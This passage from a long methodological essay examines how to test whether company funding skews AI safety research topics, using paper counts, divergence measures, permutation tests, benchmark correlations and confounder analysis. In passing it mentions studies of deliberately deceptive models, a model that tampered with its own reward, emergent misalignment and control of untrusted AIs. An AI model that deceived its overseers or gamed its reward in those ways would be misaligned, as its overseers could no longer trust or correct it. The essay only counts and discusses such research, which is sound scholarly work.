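Only three of the intervals exclude 1. Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers than universities did to misinformation and medical uses, and about twice the share to accuracy, which covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. The other seven topics make up about 3.0% of company papers and 5.4% of university papers, a wider gap than the 4% and 6% for all eight topics.

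The result for behavioural risks is the easiest to misread, because companies published only six papers on sycophancy, persuasion and similar subjects. Universities gave these subjects almost the same share of their papers, and the interval is so wide that the companies' share could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the universities' share to more than double it. One could still reasonably argue that companies should publish more on these subjects.

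All these intervals are approximate because the formula assumes that each paper counts as one. A count of 8 might represent eight papers written entirely by company staff, or sixteen papers on which company staff were half the authors. The interval should be narrower in the second case. It should be wider when one team has written several papers on the same subject, which happens often.

Some of the published totals are also inconsistent. Strauss and colleagues give 57 university papers on medical uses in their text and 53 in their table. They give authorship-adjusted totals of 1,527 and 3,578 in one place and 1,272 and 3,140 in another. These differences don't matter much, since using the smaller adjusted totals only raises the misinformation ratio from 0.35 to 0.37.

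Changing the denominator matters more. Only 38% of the misinformation papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety or reliability research, so the table mostly describes how companies and universities divide their generative AI research as a whole. Measuring bias within AI safety would mean dividing by each group's number of safety papers, which after adjustment was 255 for companies and 438 for universities. Strauss and colleagues don't report the 38% separately for companies and universities. If the safety share of each topic is the same for both groups, the misinformation ratio falls to 0.26 and the behavioural risks ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.64. The ratios fall because companies publish relatively more safety research, so a given number of papers is a smaller share of it.

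One could also weight papers by their citations, on the grounds that an ignored paper adds little to a field's knowledge. By this measure, medical uses have almost the same share in both groups (a ratio of 0.93), and behavioural risks have about twice the share in company research that they have in university research. Misinformation still has a low ratio, 0.26. But citation totals are a better guide to influence than to how an organisation divides its effort, because they depend heavily on a few popular papers and a company's fame may attract citations whatever the topic.

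### One number for the whole portfolio

Ratios describe one topic at a time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two portfolios differ across all topics. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) used it to compare the words in books, and the same calculation works for comparing the topics in groups of papers.

It starts with entropy, a measure of how evenly a group spreads its papers over topics. If *P* is the list of a group's topic shares, and *p* is the share of one topic:

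H(*P*) = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum runs over all topics. Now let *P* be the companies' shares, *Q* the independent researchers' shares, and *M* the average of the two, topic by topic. Then:

divergence = H(*M*) − ½ H(*P*) − ½ H(*Q*)

The result is 0 if both groups have exactly the same shares and 1 if they have no topics in common.

In the earlier example, a company and an independent group each had 100 papers. The company had 50 on controlling AI systems, 30 on deepfakes and misinformation, and 20 on fairness. The independent group had 50, 10 and 40. Their average portfolio is 50%, 20% and 30%, with an entropy of 1.485. The company's entropy is also 1.485 and the independent group's is 1.361, for a mean of 1.423. The divergence is the average portfolio's entropy minus that mean, 1.485 − 1.423, or about 0.062.

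Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two groups, then draws a random paper from it. Before seeing the paper, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about which group it came from. Learning the paper's topic removes 0.062 bits of that uncertainty on average, or about 6%. The groups' portfolios differ, but a paper's topic is still a poor guide to which group wrote it.

The total can also be split among the topics, as *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) explains for words. Here the topic of deepfakes and misinformation contributes 0.038, fairness contributes 0.025, and controlling AI systems contributes nothing. The first two topics each have a gap of 20 percentage points, but deepfakes and misinformation contributes more because it is the rarer topic, which makes the same gap relatively larger.

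Merging topics can reduce the divergence but never increase it. In the example, counting deepfakes and misinformation as ethics makes the divergence zero, while counting them as safety makes it 0.035. Two divergences are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same list of topics.

Entropy alone is less useful for detecting topic bias. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) uses it to compare the diversity of academic and industrial AI research. But a group with topic shares of 50%, 30% and 20% has the same entropy as one with shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, even though they favour different topics. The same study reports that papers with even one industrial author tend to resemble industrial papers in their topics, and attributes this to the industrial author's involvement. Companies may equally be choosing to collaborate with academics who already study what interests them. Either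 way, joint papers should probably be a separate group, because splitting them by authorship, as Strauss and colleagues did, credits universities with part of each industry-like paper and makes the two groups look more alike.

Strauss and colleagues' eight safety categories would work for calculating a divergence because every safety paper belongs to exactly one. Their eight high-risk subjects are unsuitable because they leave out about 95% of the papers, and some papers may fall under two.

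### Could chance explain the difference?

Even if two groups had identical interests, their published papers would almost never have identical topic shares. Because the divergence can't be negative, these random differences can only raise it above zero. Shade and Altmann show that the size of this error depends on the amount of text and on whether the two texts differ in length. With three topics and 100 papers in each group, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.007. With thirty equally common topics, the average is roughly 0.1, which is more than the 0.062 in the example.

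A permutation test takes care of this. The investigator puts all 200 papers in one pile, deals 100 of them at random into a pretend "company" group and the rest into a pretend "independent" group, and calculates the divergence. After repeating this, say, 10,000 times, the investigator counts how often the random groups differed at least as much as the real ones did:

p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the real divergence) / (1 + number of shuffles)

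A small p-value means that random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones. In the example, only about two shuffles in 10,000 would reach 0.062, so chance is a poor explanation.

The shuffling should exchange labels only between papers from the same year, so that changes in the field over time aren't mistaken for differences between companies and universities. AI safety has changed quickly. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. By that count, almost 60% of the safety papers from those six years appeared in 2025. If a topic was popular in 2021 and has faded since, and companies published most of their safety papers later than universities did, companies would seem to avoid the topic even if both groups had given it the same share of their papers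 every year.

Testing many topics also makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% threshold and eight independent tests, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm even if there are no real differences. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which is designed to avoid any false alarms. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and is designed to limit the proportion of false alarms among the results it accepts as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/8, the next with 0.05 × 2/8 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

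The choice of correction affects what one can conclude from Strauss and colleagues' counts. The approximate p-values are 0.006 for misinformation, 0.010 for medical uses and 0.012 for accuracy, and all the others are at least 0.15. All three differences are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only misinformation is significant under Bonferroni, and that result depends on rounding. If the true adjusted counts were 8.5 and 52.5 instead of 8 and 53, the p-value would be about 0.0085 and misinformation would not be significant under Bonferroni either. The counts are good evidence that companies and universities differ on at least one of these topics, but weaker evidence that they differ on any particular one.

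Shuffling individual papers also treats them as unrelated, when many come from the same laboratory and reflect the same few people's interests. A more cautious test would keep each institution's papers together and shuffle the labels "company" and "university" among institutions. There are only 462 ways to label five of the eleven institutions as companies, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/462, or about 0.002. With a Bonferroni correction for 24 or more topics, no difference could be significant, however large. Readers can't run this test on the high-risk subjects, because Strauss and colleagues publish those counts only for companies and universities as groups. A general claim about AI companies would require data from more institutions, not just more papers.

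### What the gap between companies and universities can mean

Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, or 63%. Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 8%. The combined results for companies therefore mostly reflect Google's research. Averaging each topic's share of papers across the five companies, so that each company counts equally, would show whether the others follow the same pattern.

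Coverage of the companies is also uneven. OpenAlex contains no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues copied Anthropic's research list from its website and did the same for OpenAI. They did not do this for Meta or Google DeepMind, and they acknowledge that the sample probably understates the companies' impact because Meta's site is missing. They counted everything they kept from the Anthropic and OpenAI sites as generative AI research, while papers from other institutions had to match a search term. They also left out system cards, in which developers describe a model's risks and the tests they ran on it. Strauss and colleagues point out that developers acknowledge persuasion risks in these documents, so the study may miss some of the companies' work on behavioural risks.

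Some of the keyword lists are narrow. The medical list contains "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" but not "patient" or "diagnosis", and the misinformation list contains "spam" and "phishing" but not "deepfake" or "propaganda". If companies and universities use the missing words equally often, the counts will be too low but the ratios about right. But if a university medical school writes about clinicians while a company writes about diagnosis, the list would count only the university's paper, and the ratio will be wrong. The behavioural list has a different weakness. It includes "reward-hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training, and a paper about that may have nothing to do with how a product affects its users.

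Sorting by language model had a similar problem with categories. The definition of the post-deployment category mentions sycophancy and persuasiveness, but the model filed several papers on these subjects under alignment and other headings, so Strauss and colleagues counted them separately. They also asked two AI models how many of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantially with systems in real use. The models put the share at only about 15% to 35%, but it was similar for companies and universities. So in testing and evaluation, one of the categories on which companies concentrate most, there was no sign that they avoided real-world use more than universities did.

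Strauss and colleagues compare employers rather than funders, which is the most serious limitation for a study of funding. A Stanford professor with a large grant from Google counts as a university author, and so does a doctoral student who depends on free access to a company's models. Such undetected ties usually shrink the measured gap between company and university research. Comparing employers also mixes the effect of funding with the effects of expertise, access to internal data and managers assigning tasks.

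Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities both to profit and to what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes that treats the model itself as the source of danger. People with this concern would naturally study alignment before hospital software, whoever paid them. Strauss and colleagues add that the same outlook reached universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. Both universities are in the comparison group, so the gap between company and independent research may understate any effect of these beliefs on company research.

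Silva's results make this explanation more plausible. Only 11% of the safety papers in that study mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. A company that recruited mainly from the safety community might therefore publish little about such harms without anyone steering its researchers away from them. But the decision to recruit from that community could reflect the company's interests.

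### A model from social media research

A study of funding needs to cover authors' past ties as well as their current employers. Gnewuch and Ruas linked AI papers to their funders, but they used the data mainly to study citations. The closest model is a study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who found recent company ties in 49% of 295 social media papers and compared how common these ties were across five citation clusters.

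If ties had nothing to do with topic, about 49% of the papers in every cluster should have them. The share was close to that in the clusters on mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. Ties were more common than expected in the cluster on misinformation sharing and rare in the one on platform dynamics. Judging by their abstracts, papers on misinformation sharing often describe experiments on people who share false headlines, while papers on platform dynamics use more terms about the structure and dynamics of networks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with their concern that companies draw attention away from the design of their platforms.

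The misinformation-sharing cluster contains nearly twice as many papers as the platform-dynamics cluster, but its papers receive about half as many academic citations on average. This makes it less likely that the cluster is larger simply because scientists are more interested in the subject, though researchers in some subjects also cite one another more often than in others.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Strauss and colleagues, who found that companies publish relatively little on misinformation, because the word covers different subjects in the two studies. In the social media study, the central question is why users pass on false stories. Strauss and colleagues' keyword search covers spam, phishing and false information in papers about language models, and many of these papers presumably concern what the models can produce. If a topic called "misinformation" contained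 both kinds of paper, the two tendencies might cancel out. It would be better to record separately whether a paper examines the product or the people who use it.

With 295 papers, the comparison can detect only large differences. In the smallest cluster, which has 31 papers, chance alone could easily move the proportion with ties by 18 percentage points in either direction. The three clusters that matched expectations could therefore still contain moderate differences.

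A small share of researchers also accounts for most of the ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each of the 1,210 authors received money from a company or collaborated with its staff, counting each company separately. The top 10% of authors had 79% of the total. One or two well-connected teams could therefore have written many of the papers in a cluster. A test that shuffled papers individually would then overstate the evidence, so shuffling whole teams would be safer.

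The researchers estimated how many ties they had missed by checking the CVs of journal editors. They identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers and searched for their CVs, which sometimes list funding that neither the company nor any published paper mentions. Public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor (interval 5% to 25%). Most of the missing years involved Meta (61%) or Google (32%).

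The study found at least 49% of the papers with ties, because it found ties in 49% of all 295 papers. This rate is higher than 14% because a paper counts as tied if even one author has one detectable connection, and people with many years of support are easier to detect at least once. The missed ties could still greatly reduce the measured differences in topic shares between tied and untied papers. If 70% of the papers really had ties, and the missed ones were a random sample of these, the measured differences would be only about three-fifths of the true ones.

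Editors also affect which topics a journal publishes. About a third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with a recent company tie. If such editors preferred certain topics, they could change the mix of topics among independent authors' papers too, and comparing authors with and without company ties would not reveal this effect.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate steering from selection as the cause of the pattern. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, but the data don't show whether ties help scientists become prominent or prominence attracts ties. The researchers also compared only broad topics, so two papers on misinformation sharing count as the same topic even if one is about how to educate users and the other is about why a platform recommended the false story.

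## Testing whether the gaps follow company incentives

If funding biases which topics a company studies, it should publish relatively more than independent researchers on topics that help it and relatively less on topics that threaten it. A difference between company and independent research is not by itself evidence of bias, because expertise or access to models could also produce one.

An investigator has to settle what each topic is worth to a developer before anyone looks at the counts, because almost any set of results can be explained by company incentives afterwards. In the counts by Strauss and colleagues, companies favoured accuracy, which fits because accurate products sell better. They published relatively little on medical uses, which seems not to fit because hospitals are valuable customers. But someone who believes in the bias could reply that papers on medical risks frighten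 hospitals away.

### Scoring topics without seeing the counts

The investigator writes a short description of each topic and gives the descriptions to several coders who have not seen the paper counts. Each coder scores every topic from −2 (findings could seriously hurt a developer's sales, reputation or legal position) to +2 (findings would clearly help). The investigator averages the scores and checks whether the topics with high scores are also the ones with high company-to-independent ratios. Spearman's rank correlation is suitable because it uses only the order of the topics, so one extreme ratio can't dominate the result. If there are no ties:

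ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of topics and *d* is the difference between a topic's rank by score and its rank by ratio. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Take these invented numbers:

| Topic | Average score | Company-to-independent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +1.8 | 2.0 |
| False statements | +1.2 | 1.1 |
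| Resisting misuse | +0.5 | 1.4 |
| Deceptive models | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Job losses | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Addictive use | −1.7 | 0.6 |

Four topics are one rank out of place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Of the 720 possible orders of six topics, 12 match the scores at least this well, so a random order would do so 1.7% of the time. With three topics, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six, so the test needs a fairly long list. The topics also have to be distinct, because splitting "addictive use" into three near-synonyms would count the same gap three times.

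Coders who follow AI safety already have some idea of what companies publish, so hiding the counts doesn't fully blind them. Product managers or technology lawyers might be better judges. They will disagree about some topics, and the investigator should report the result with and without those topics.

### The first attempt

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) made the first attempt to compare AI companies' safety papers with the companies' incentives. They searched the companies' websites, and preprint titles by keyword, to collect 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each paper to one of eleven topics.

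They then discussed three incentives for a company to research each topic: improving its reputation, complying with regulation, and making its products more useful. The last column of the table below summarizes their comments on usefulness.

| Topic | Papers | Share | Expected effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Much more helpful systems |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect, but could be large |
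| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | May show how to make systems more capable |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Could limit what systems can do |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | More reliable systems |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Unlikely to help soon |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | None, except wider deployment |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little |
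| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Agents that cooperate better |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | None, except wider deployment |

Training on human feedback uses people's judgements of a model's answers. It fits all three incentives well because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce offensive or illegal text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside a model.

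Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them, much as biologists study mice. All three incentives discourage companies from doing this research. News that a company has built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and the findings could encourage regulation. The findings could also make the company easier to sue by showing that it knew about the danger.

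The paper counts fit the comments on usefulness quite well. Delaney and colleagues expected six topics (human feedback, interpretability, robustness, evaluations, honesty and multi-agent safety) to bring at least some benefit to products, and these account for 72 of the 80 papers. Only 14 of the 462 ways to pick six topics out of eleven would cover 72 papers or more, so a random pick would do this well about 3% of the time. But whether the pattern looks like more than luck depends on counting interpretability among the six, which is debatable because they call its benefits indirect. If it moves to the other group, the remaining five topics have 53 papers, and the probability rises to 21%.

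### Weaknesses of the 2024 study

The same three people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so either task could have influenced the other. Their treatment of control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, shows how much room there was for judgement. Companies had published nothing on control, and Delaney and colleagues found few incentives for them to start. They suggested that companies might dislike publicity for a technique that assumes their models have bad intentions, which resembles their argument about model organisms. Yet they listed model organisms as a topic companies would probably continue to neglect, while they expected work on control to grow if outsiders showed it was promising.

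A reader questioned this in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong forum post about the study, and pointed out that the regulatory incentive for model organisms could run the other way. If a company tried to build misaligned models and found it difficult, that would suggest that alignment is easier than people feared and weaken the case for regulation. Blind coders would face the same ambiguity, but the counts would not influence how they resolved it.

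A bigger problem is that the study has no comparison group, so human feedback may be just as popular with researchers who have no ties to companies. Silva found that interpretability and related work made up 32.5% of safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, compared with 24% of the companies' portfolio. The categories and periods differ, so a ratio of the two would be misleading, but the figures are not evidence that companies overdo interpretability. Delaney and colleagues also credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers (their table has 19) and suggest that the topic's popularity may reflect that company's history and values more than corporate incentives in general.

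A comparison group would also help with topics that are both profitable and important. Both a sincere safety researcher and someone who only wanted to sell more software might study robustness. If a topic attracts companies because it is important, it should attract independent researchers too, and the ratio should stay near 1. A share alone can't separate the two motives. Delaney and colleagues were mainly trying to help governments and philanthropists avoid duplicating the companies' work, though, and for that purpose the companies' own portfolio matters most.

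Delaney and colleagues' search missed some papers. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, listed three of the company's interpretability papers it missed. Adding them would raise the topic's share only from 24% to 27%. The omission is more serious in multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with one another. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how agents cooperate, but it didn't meet the search criteria. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the 0% share for multi-agent safety understates the companies' interest.

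Assigning each paper to a single topic affects the counts for rare topics most. Researchers led by Anthropic's Carson Denison got a model to tamper with its own reward. Delaney and colleagues discuss this experiment under power-seeking and note its overlap with model organisms. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden bad behaviour for testing detection methods, lists the experiment among earlier model organisms. If it is one of the three power-seeking papers, moving it would double the number of papers on model organisms. Coders could avoid this by splitting a paper's credit among all the topics it covers.

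Incentives can also affect how well a company studies a topic. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to research safety evaluations, partly because regulators increasingly require them, but also have reasons to design tests that are easy to pass. The paper counts in the table wouldn't distinguish nine papers on lenient evaluations from nine on strict ones.

### What happened to the forecasts

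Delaney and colleagues also used their analysis to predict what companies would do next. This tests the analysis better than checking its fit with past papers, because they could not have adjusted their judgements in September 2024 to suit papers from 2025. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to remain unattractive to companies. Safety by design means looking for alternatives to today's AI methods that would be safe for more fundamental reasons.

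The forecast for model organisms was wrong about at least one company. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained versions of GPT-4o, one of the company's main models at the time, on narrow datasets that made the models misbehave much more widely, and they studied how to reverse the effect. Delaney and colleagues thought a company would avoid this kind of publicity. They may have underestimated the topic's practical value, since a developer that trains models on new data every month has good reason to learn which data will make them misbehave.

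They had said Anthropic might continue its work on model organisms regardless of its incentives, and it did. In 2025, a team led by Anthropic's Samuel Marks trained a model to hide its real objective and asked four other teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench*.

Google DeepMind has worked openly on multi-agent safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, five of its researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argued that human-level AI might first emerge from groups of cooperating agents that each lack that level of ability. They proposed testing such groups in closed virtual markets with rules, records and oversight. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a research fund of up to $10 million with several partners, including the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research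 agency.

Delaney and colleagues hedged this forecast, noting that DeepMind already did relevant work and that the topic would matter more as companies built more autonomous systems. The topic has since come to matter more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for agents that stay safe when they interact, and illustrates the need with Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool that divides work among several agents. DeepMind's interest therefore contradicts the forecast but still fits the theory behind it, because the topic has become more useful to companies. A theory that can explain both why companies neglect a topic and why they pursue it is hard to test, so a forecaster should state in advance which changes in circumstances would alter the prediction.

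The fund also complicates later comparisons. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million to independent and academic researchers. According to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Israeli university Technion, the call drew on three papers, the first of which was *Distributional AGI Safety*. Papers from these grants will be company-funded research on a subject that a company's staff helped choose. An investigator who counted them as independent could wrongly conclude that outsiders had developed the same interest on their own.

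The forecast about safety by design is the most likely to have held, but there seems to be no published count of the three companies' papers on the topic since July 2024. A low count would be weak evidence about incentives, because the rest of the field has also lost interest in part of the topic. Agent foundations, which tries to define ideas like agency mathematically, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 in Silva's data, although the 2020 figure probably rests on a few dozen papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with no product to protect, long championed this work but moved away from it because it doubted that results would come in time.

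This evidence doesn't show how much the companies' portfolios have changed, because a few papers can show that a company has entered a topic but not that the topic's share of its research has grown. Delaney and colleagues published their code and data, so someone could repeat the count for 2025 and 2026. Whoever does so should compare the original forecasts with the simple prediction that rare topics stay rare. The two are almost the same for the three neglected topics, so correct forecasts there would prove little. They differ for control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, which were also rare in 2024 but which Delaney and colleagues expected to grow somewhat.

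### Measuring overlap with general capability

An investigator could avoid some arguments about usefulness by measuring how closely progress on a safety topic tracks progress in AI generally. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a company can improve it just by making its models more capable, which it would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety.

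Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where needed so that higher always meant safer. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the team treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

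| Safety topic | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising very capable systems | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowing moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Satisfying human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Fair decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting one kind of automated attack | GCG | −0.28 |
| Not flattering users | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
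| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks examined were closely tied to capability. These results partly match what companies publish. Human feedback, the companies' largest topic, aims to satisfy human preferences, a goal that correlates highly with capability. Other topics don't match. Dangerous knowledge has a strongly negative correlation, yet safety evaluations, which include tests for it, account for 11% of the companies' papers. Honesty accounts for only 4%, although TruthfulQA, a common test of it, has a correlation of 0.81. Interpretability has no score because it lacked an established benchmark, so the method leaves out nearly a quarter of the companies' papers.

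The choice of benchmark can also reverse a topic's score. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a language test, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for one measure of calibration, the Brier score, but only 0.20 for another, the root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so more accurate models score well on it even if they are no better calibrated. An investigator could make calibration look commercially attractive or unattractive by choosing between the two measures.

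Later studies of newer models have found the same instability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when they averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised safe ones. The second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models. The correlation between R-Judge and another safety benchmark was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across eighteen.

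Other recent benchmarks give conflicting results on whether more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, reports that more capable models generally behave more safely. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found that the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse on avoiding harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. It treats that rating as a measure of capability, while Ren and colleagues used an earlier version of the rating as a measure of alignment.

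It would therefore be safer to score each topic on several benchmarks chosen in advance, and to check that the topics rank in the same order when different models are tested. The scores would still depend on the quality of the benchmarks, and Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found significant shortcomings across 210 of them.

### Why overlap does not prove a commercial motive

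Even if the scores were reliable and companies turned out to favour topics that overlap with capability, they might not have chosen those topics for profit. Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability research comes to be called safety research. Companies may call it that for public relations, academics may describe ordinary research as safety work to win grants, and people tend to accept a paper as safety research if a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. The last two can happen without any company money.

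A topic may also become profitable after researchers choose it for other reasons. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it later turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Research on supervising very capable systems also overlaps heavily with work on capabilities. Ren and colleagues say it caught on at Google DeepMind and Anthropic among effective altruists, members of a movement to do the most good who often worry about AI catastrophes. These researchers' beliefs could explain their choice of topic as well as their employers' profits could.

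Overlap could even discourage a company from funding a topic. Ren and colleagues argue that if making models larger will solve a safety problem on its own, researchers should work on something else. A company that agreed would spend less on overlapping topics, though it might still want to advertise its scores on them.

A more informative test would compare each topic's overlap with its company-to-independent ratio. If independent researchers favour overlapping topics as much as companies do, the overlap is better evidence of the field's habits than of the influence of company money. If companies favour them more, commercial interest and the companies' expertise in training large models both become more plausible explanations.

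## Separating the effect of funding from other causes

Companies and independent researchers may publish on different topics for reasons other than commercial interest. In AI safety, the main confounders are access to models and user data, computing power, expertise, beliefs about risk, and fashions in the field. Each would produce a somewhat different pattern of papers, so an investigator can test them separately.

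### What each confounder predicts

Many safety experiments need a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its training data, or records of what people do with it. A company has all of these for its own products. If access explains the gap in topics between companies and independent researchers, companies should favour topics that need this material whether or not the findings help them. The gap should also disappear on topics that anyone can study with a freely downloadable model. To check, an investigator can record what each paper needed (nothing special, ordinary paid use of a model, the weights, or user records) and compare the two groups at each level.

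Access to data sometimes predicts the opposite of what companies publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that many technology products routinely collect data about their users, so the companies are unusually well placed to notice harm. If access alone determined what gets published, developers should publish more than universities about how chatbots affect their users. Strauss and colleagues found no clear sign that they do. Access is therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of such papers, although companies may have done the research and kept it private.

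If differences in computing power cause the gap, it should be largest for experiments that need a lot of computing, such as those that train a large model many times. An investigator can estimate how much computing each paper used and check whether the gap remains among papers that used little. Public programmes that give academics computing time without choosing their topics offer another test. If the recipients move towards the topics that companies study, computing power probably explains part of the gap.

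If researchers' expertise determines their topics, a specialist in interpretability should write about it before joining a company, while working there and after leaving. The natural check is to compare a company's staff with university researchers who were publishing on the same subjects five years earlier.

People with the same beliefs about risk should choose the same topics whoever pays them, so a non-profit with nothing to sell should have a research portfolio much like that of a company whose staff have the same worries about AI catastrophes. What people wrote before a company hired them is the best measure of their beliefs, because a job can change someone's opinions.

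A fashion raises a topic's share in every group, so comparing papers from the same year removes most of its effect. But a gap unrelated to commercial interest will remain if one group follows fashions faster, for example if companies take up a topic a year before universities do. To check for this, an investigator can plot both groups' shares over time and see whether the universities' line matches the companies' line shifted a year later.

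Adjusting for these factors can also hide topic bias. Suppose a company gives early access to its models to people who study hacking but refuses it to people who study addictive use. Among researchers with access, company-funded and independent papers might have the same mix of topics, and the investigator would conclude that access explains the whole gap between the two groups. But the company created that gap by deciding who got access. Expertise and beliefs raise the same problem if a company hires people for them. An investigator should report the gap with and without the adjustment, and find out who controls the factor before treating it as a cause separate from funding.

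### How a funder can tilt a field without changing anyone

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows that a funder can bias a whole field without steering anyone, just by selecting and funding researchers who already work on what it likes.

Their historical case is the research on drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard used deaths as the main measure, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured how well a drug suppressed irregular beats, which took only days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method, and those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. A large trial in 1989 found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Yet Morganroth had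 recommended much the same methods before he worked with industry, so industry funding had not changed his mind.

Holman and Bruner also built a computer model of 20 scientists comparing two treatments, to rule out the possibility that funding had influenced people unconsciously. It works as follows:

- The better treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 45%, but each scientist's method makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is.
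- In each round, every scientist runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever treatment seems better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of their contacts.
- A company that sells the worse treatment funds any scientist whose method makes it look good enough, for instance by giving it a success rate above 48%. Funding pays for extra trials and has no effect on beliefs or methods.
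- Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist. The more trials a scientist runs, the more likely newcomers are to copy them.

Even small amounts of funding made the group considerably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts made it less likely still. Funding had no such effect when all the scientists used equally accurate methods, because the company then had nobody to favour.

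The model concerns methods and conclusions, but the same process can change which topics a field studies. Suppose 20 researchers write three papers a year each, and five of them work only on making models follow instructions. Those five write 15 of the field's 60 papers a year, or 25%. A company then funds them, and each writes six papers a year. Their topic now accounts for 30 of 75 papers, or 40%, although no one has changed topic. If students choose supervisors in proportion to their output, 40% of those students will train in the topic.

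The simulation shows that selection could be enough to bias a field, but it doesn't show that selection explains any particular case. It also assumes that more money leads to more output and that newcomers copy productive researchers. Both assumptions seem plausible in AI safety, but an investigator would need to check them.

### Industrial distraction

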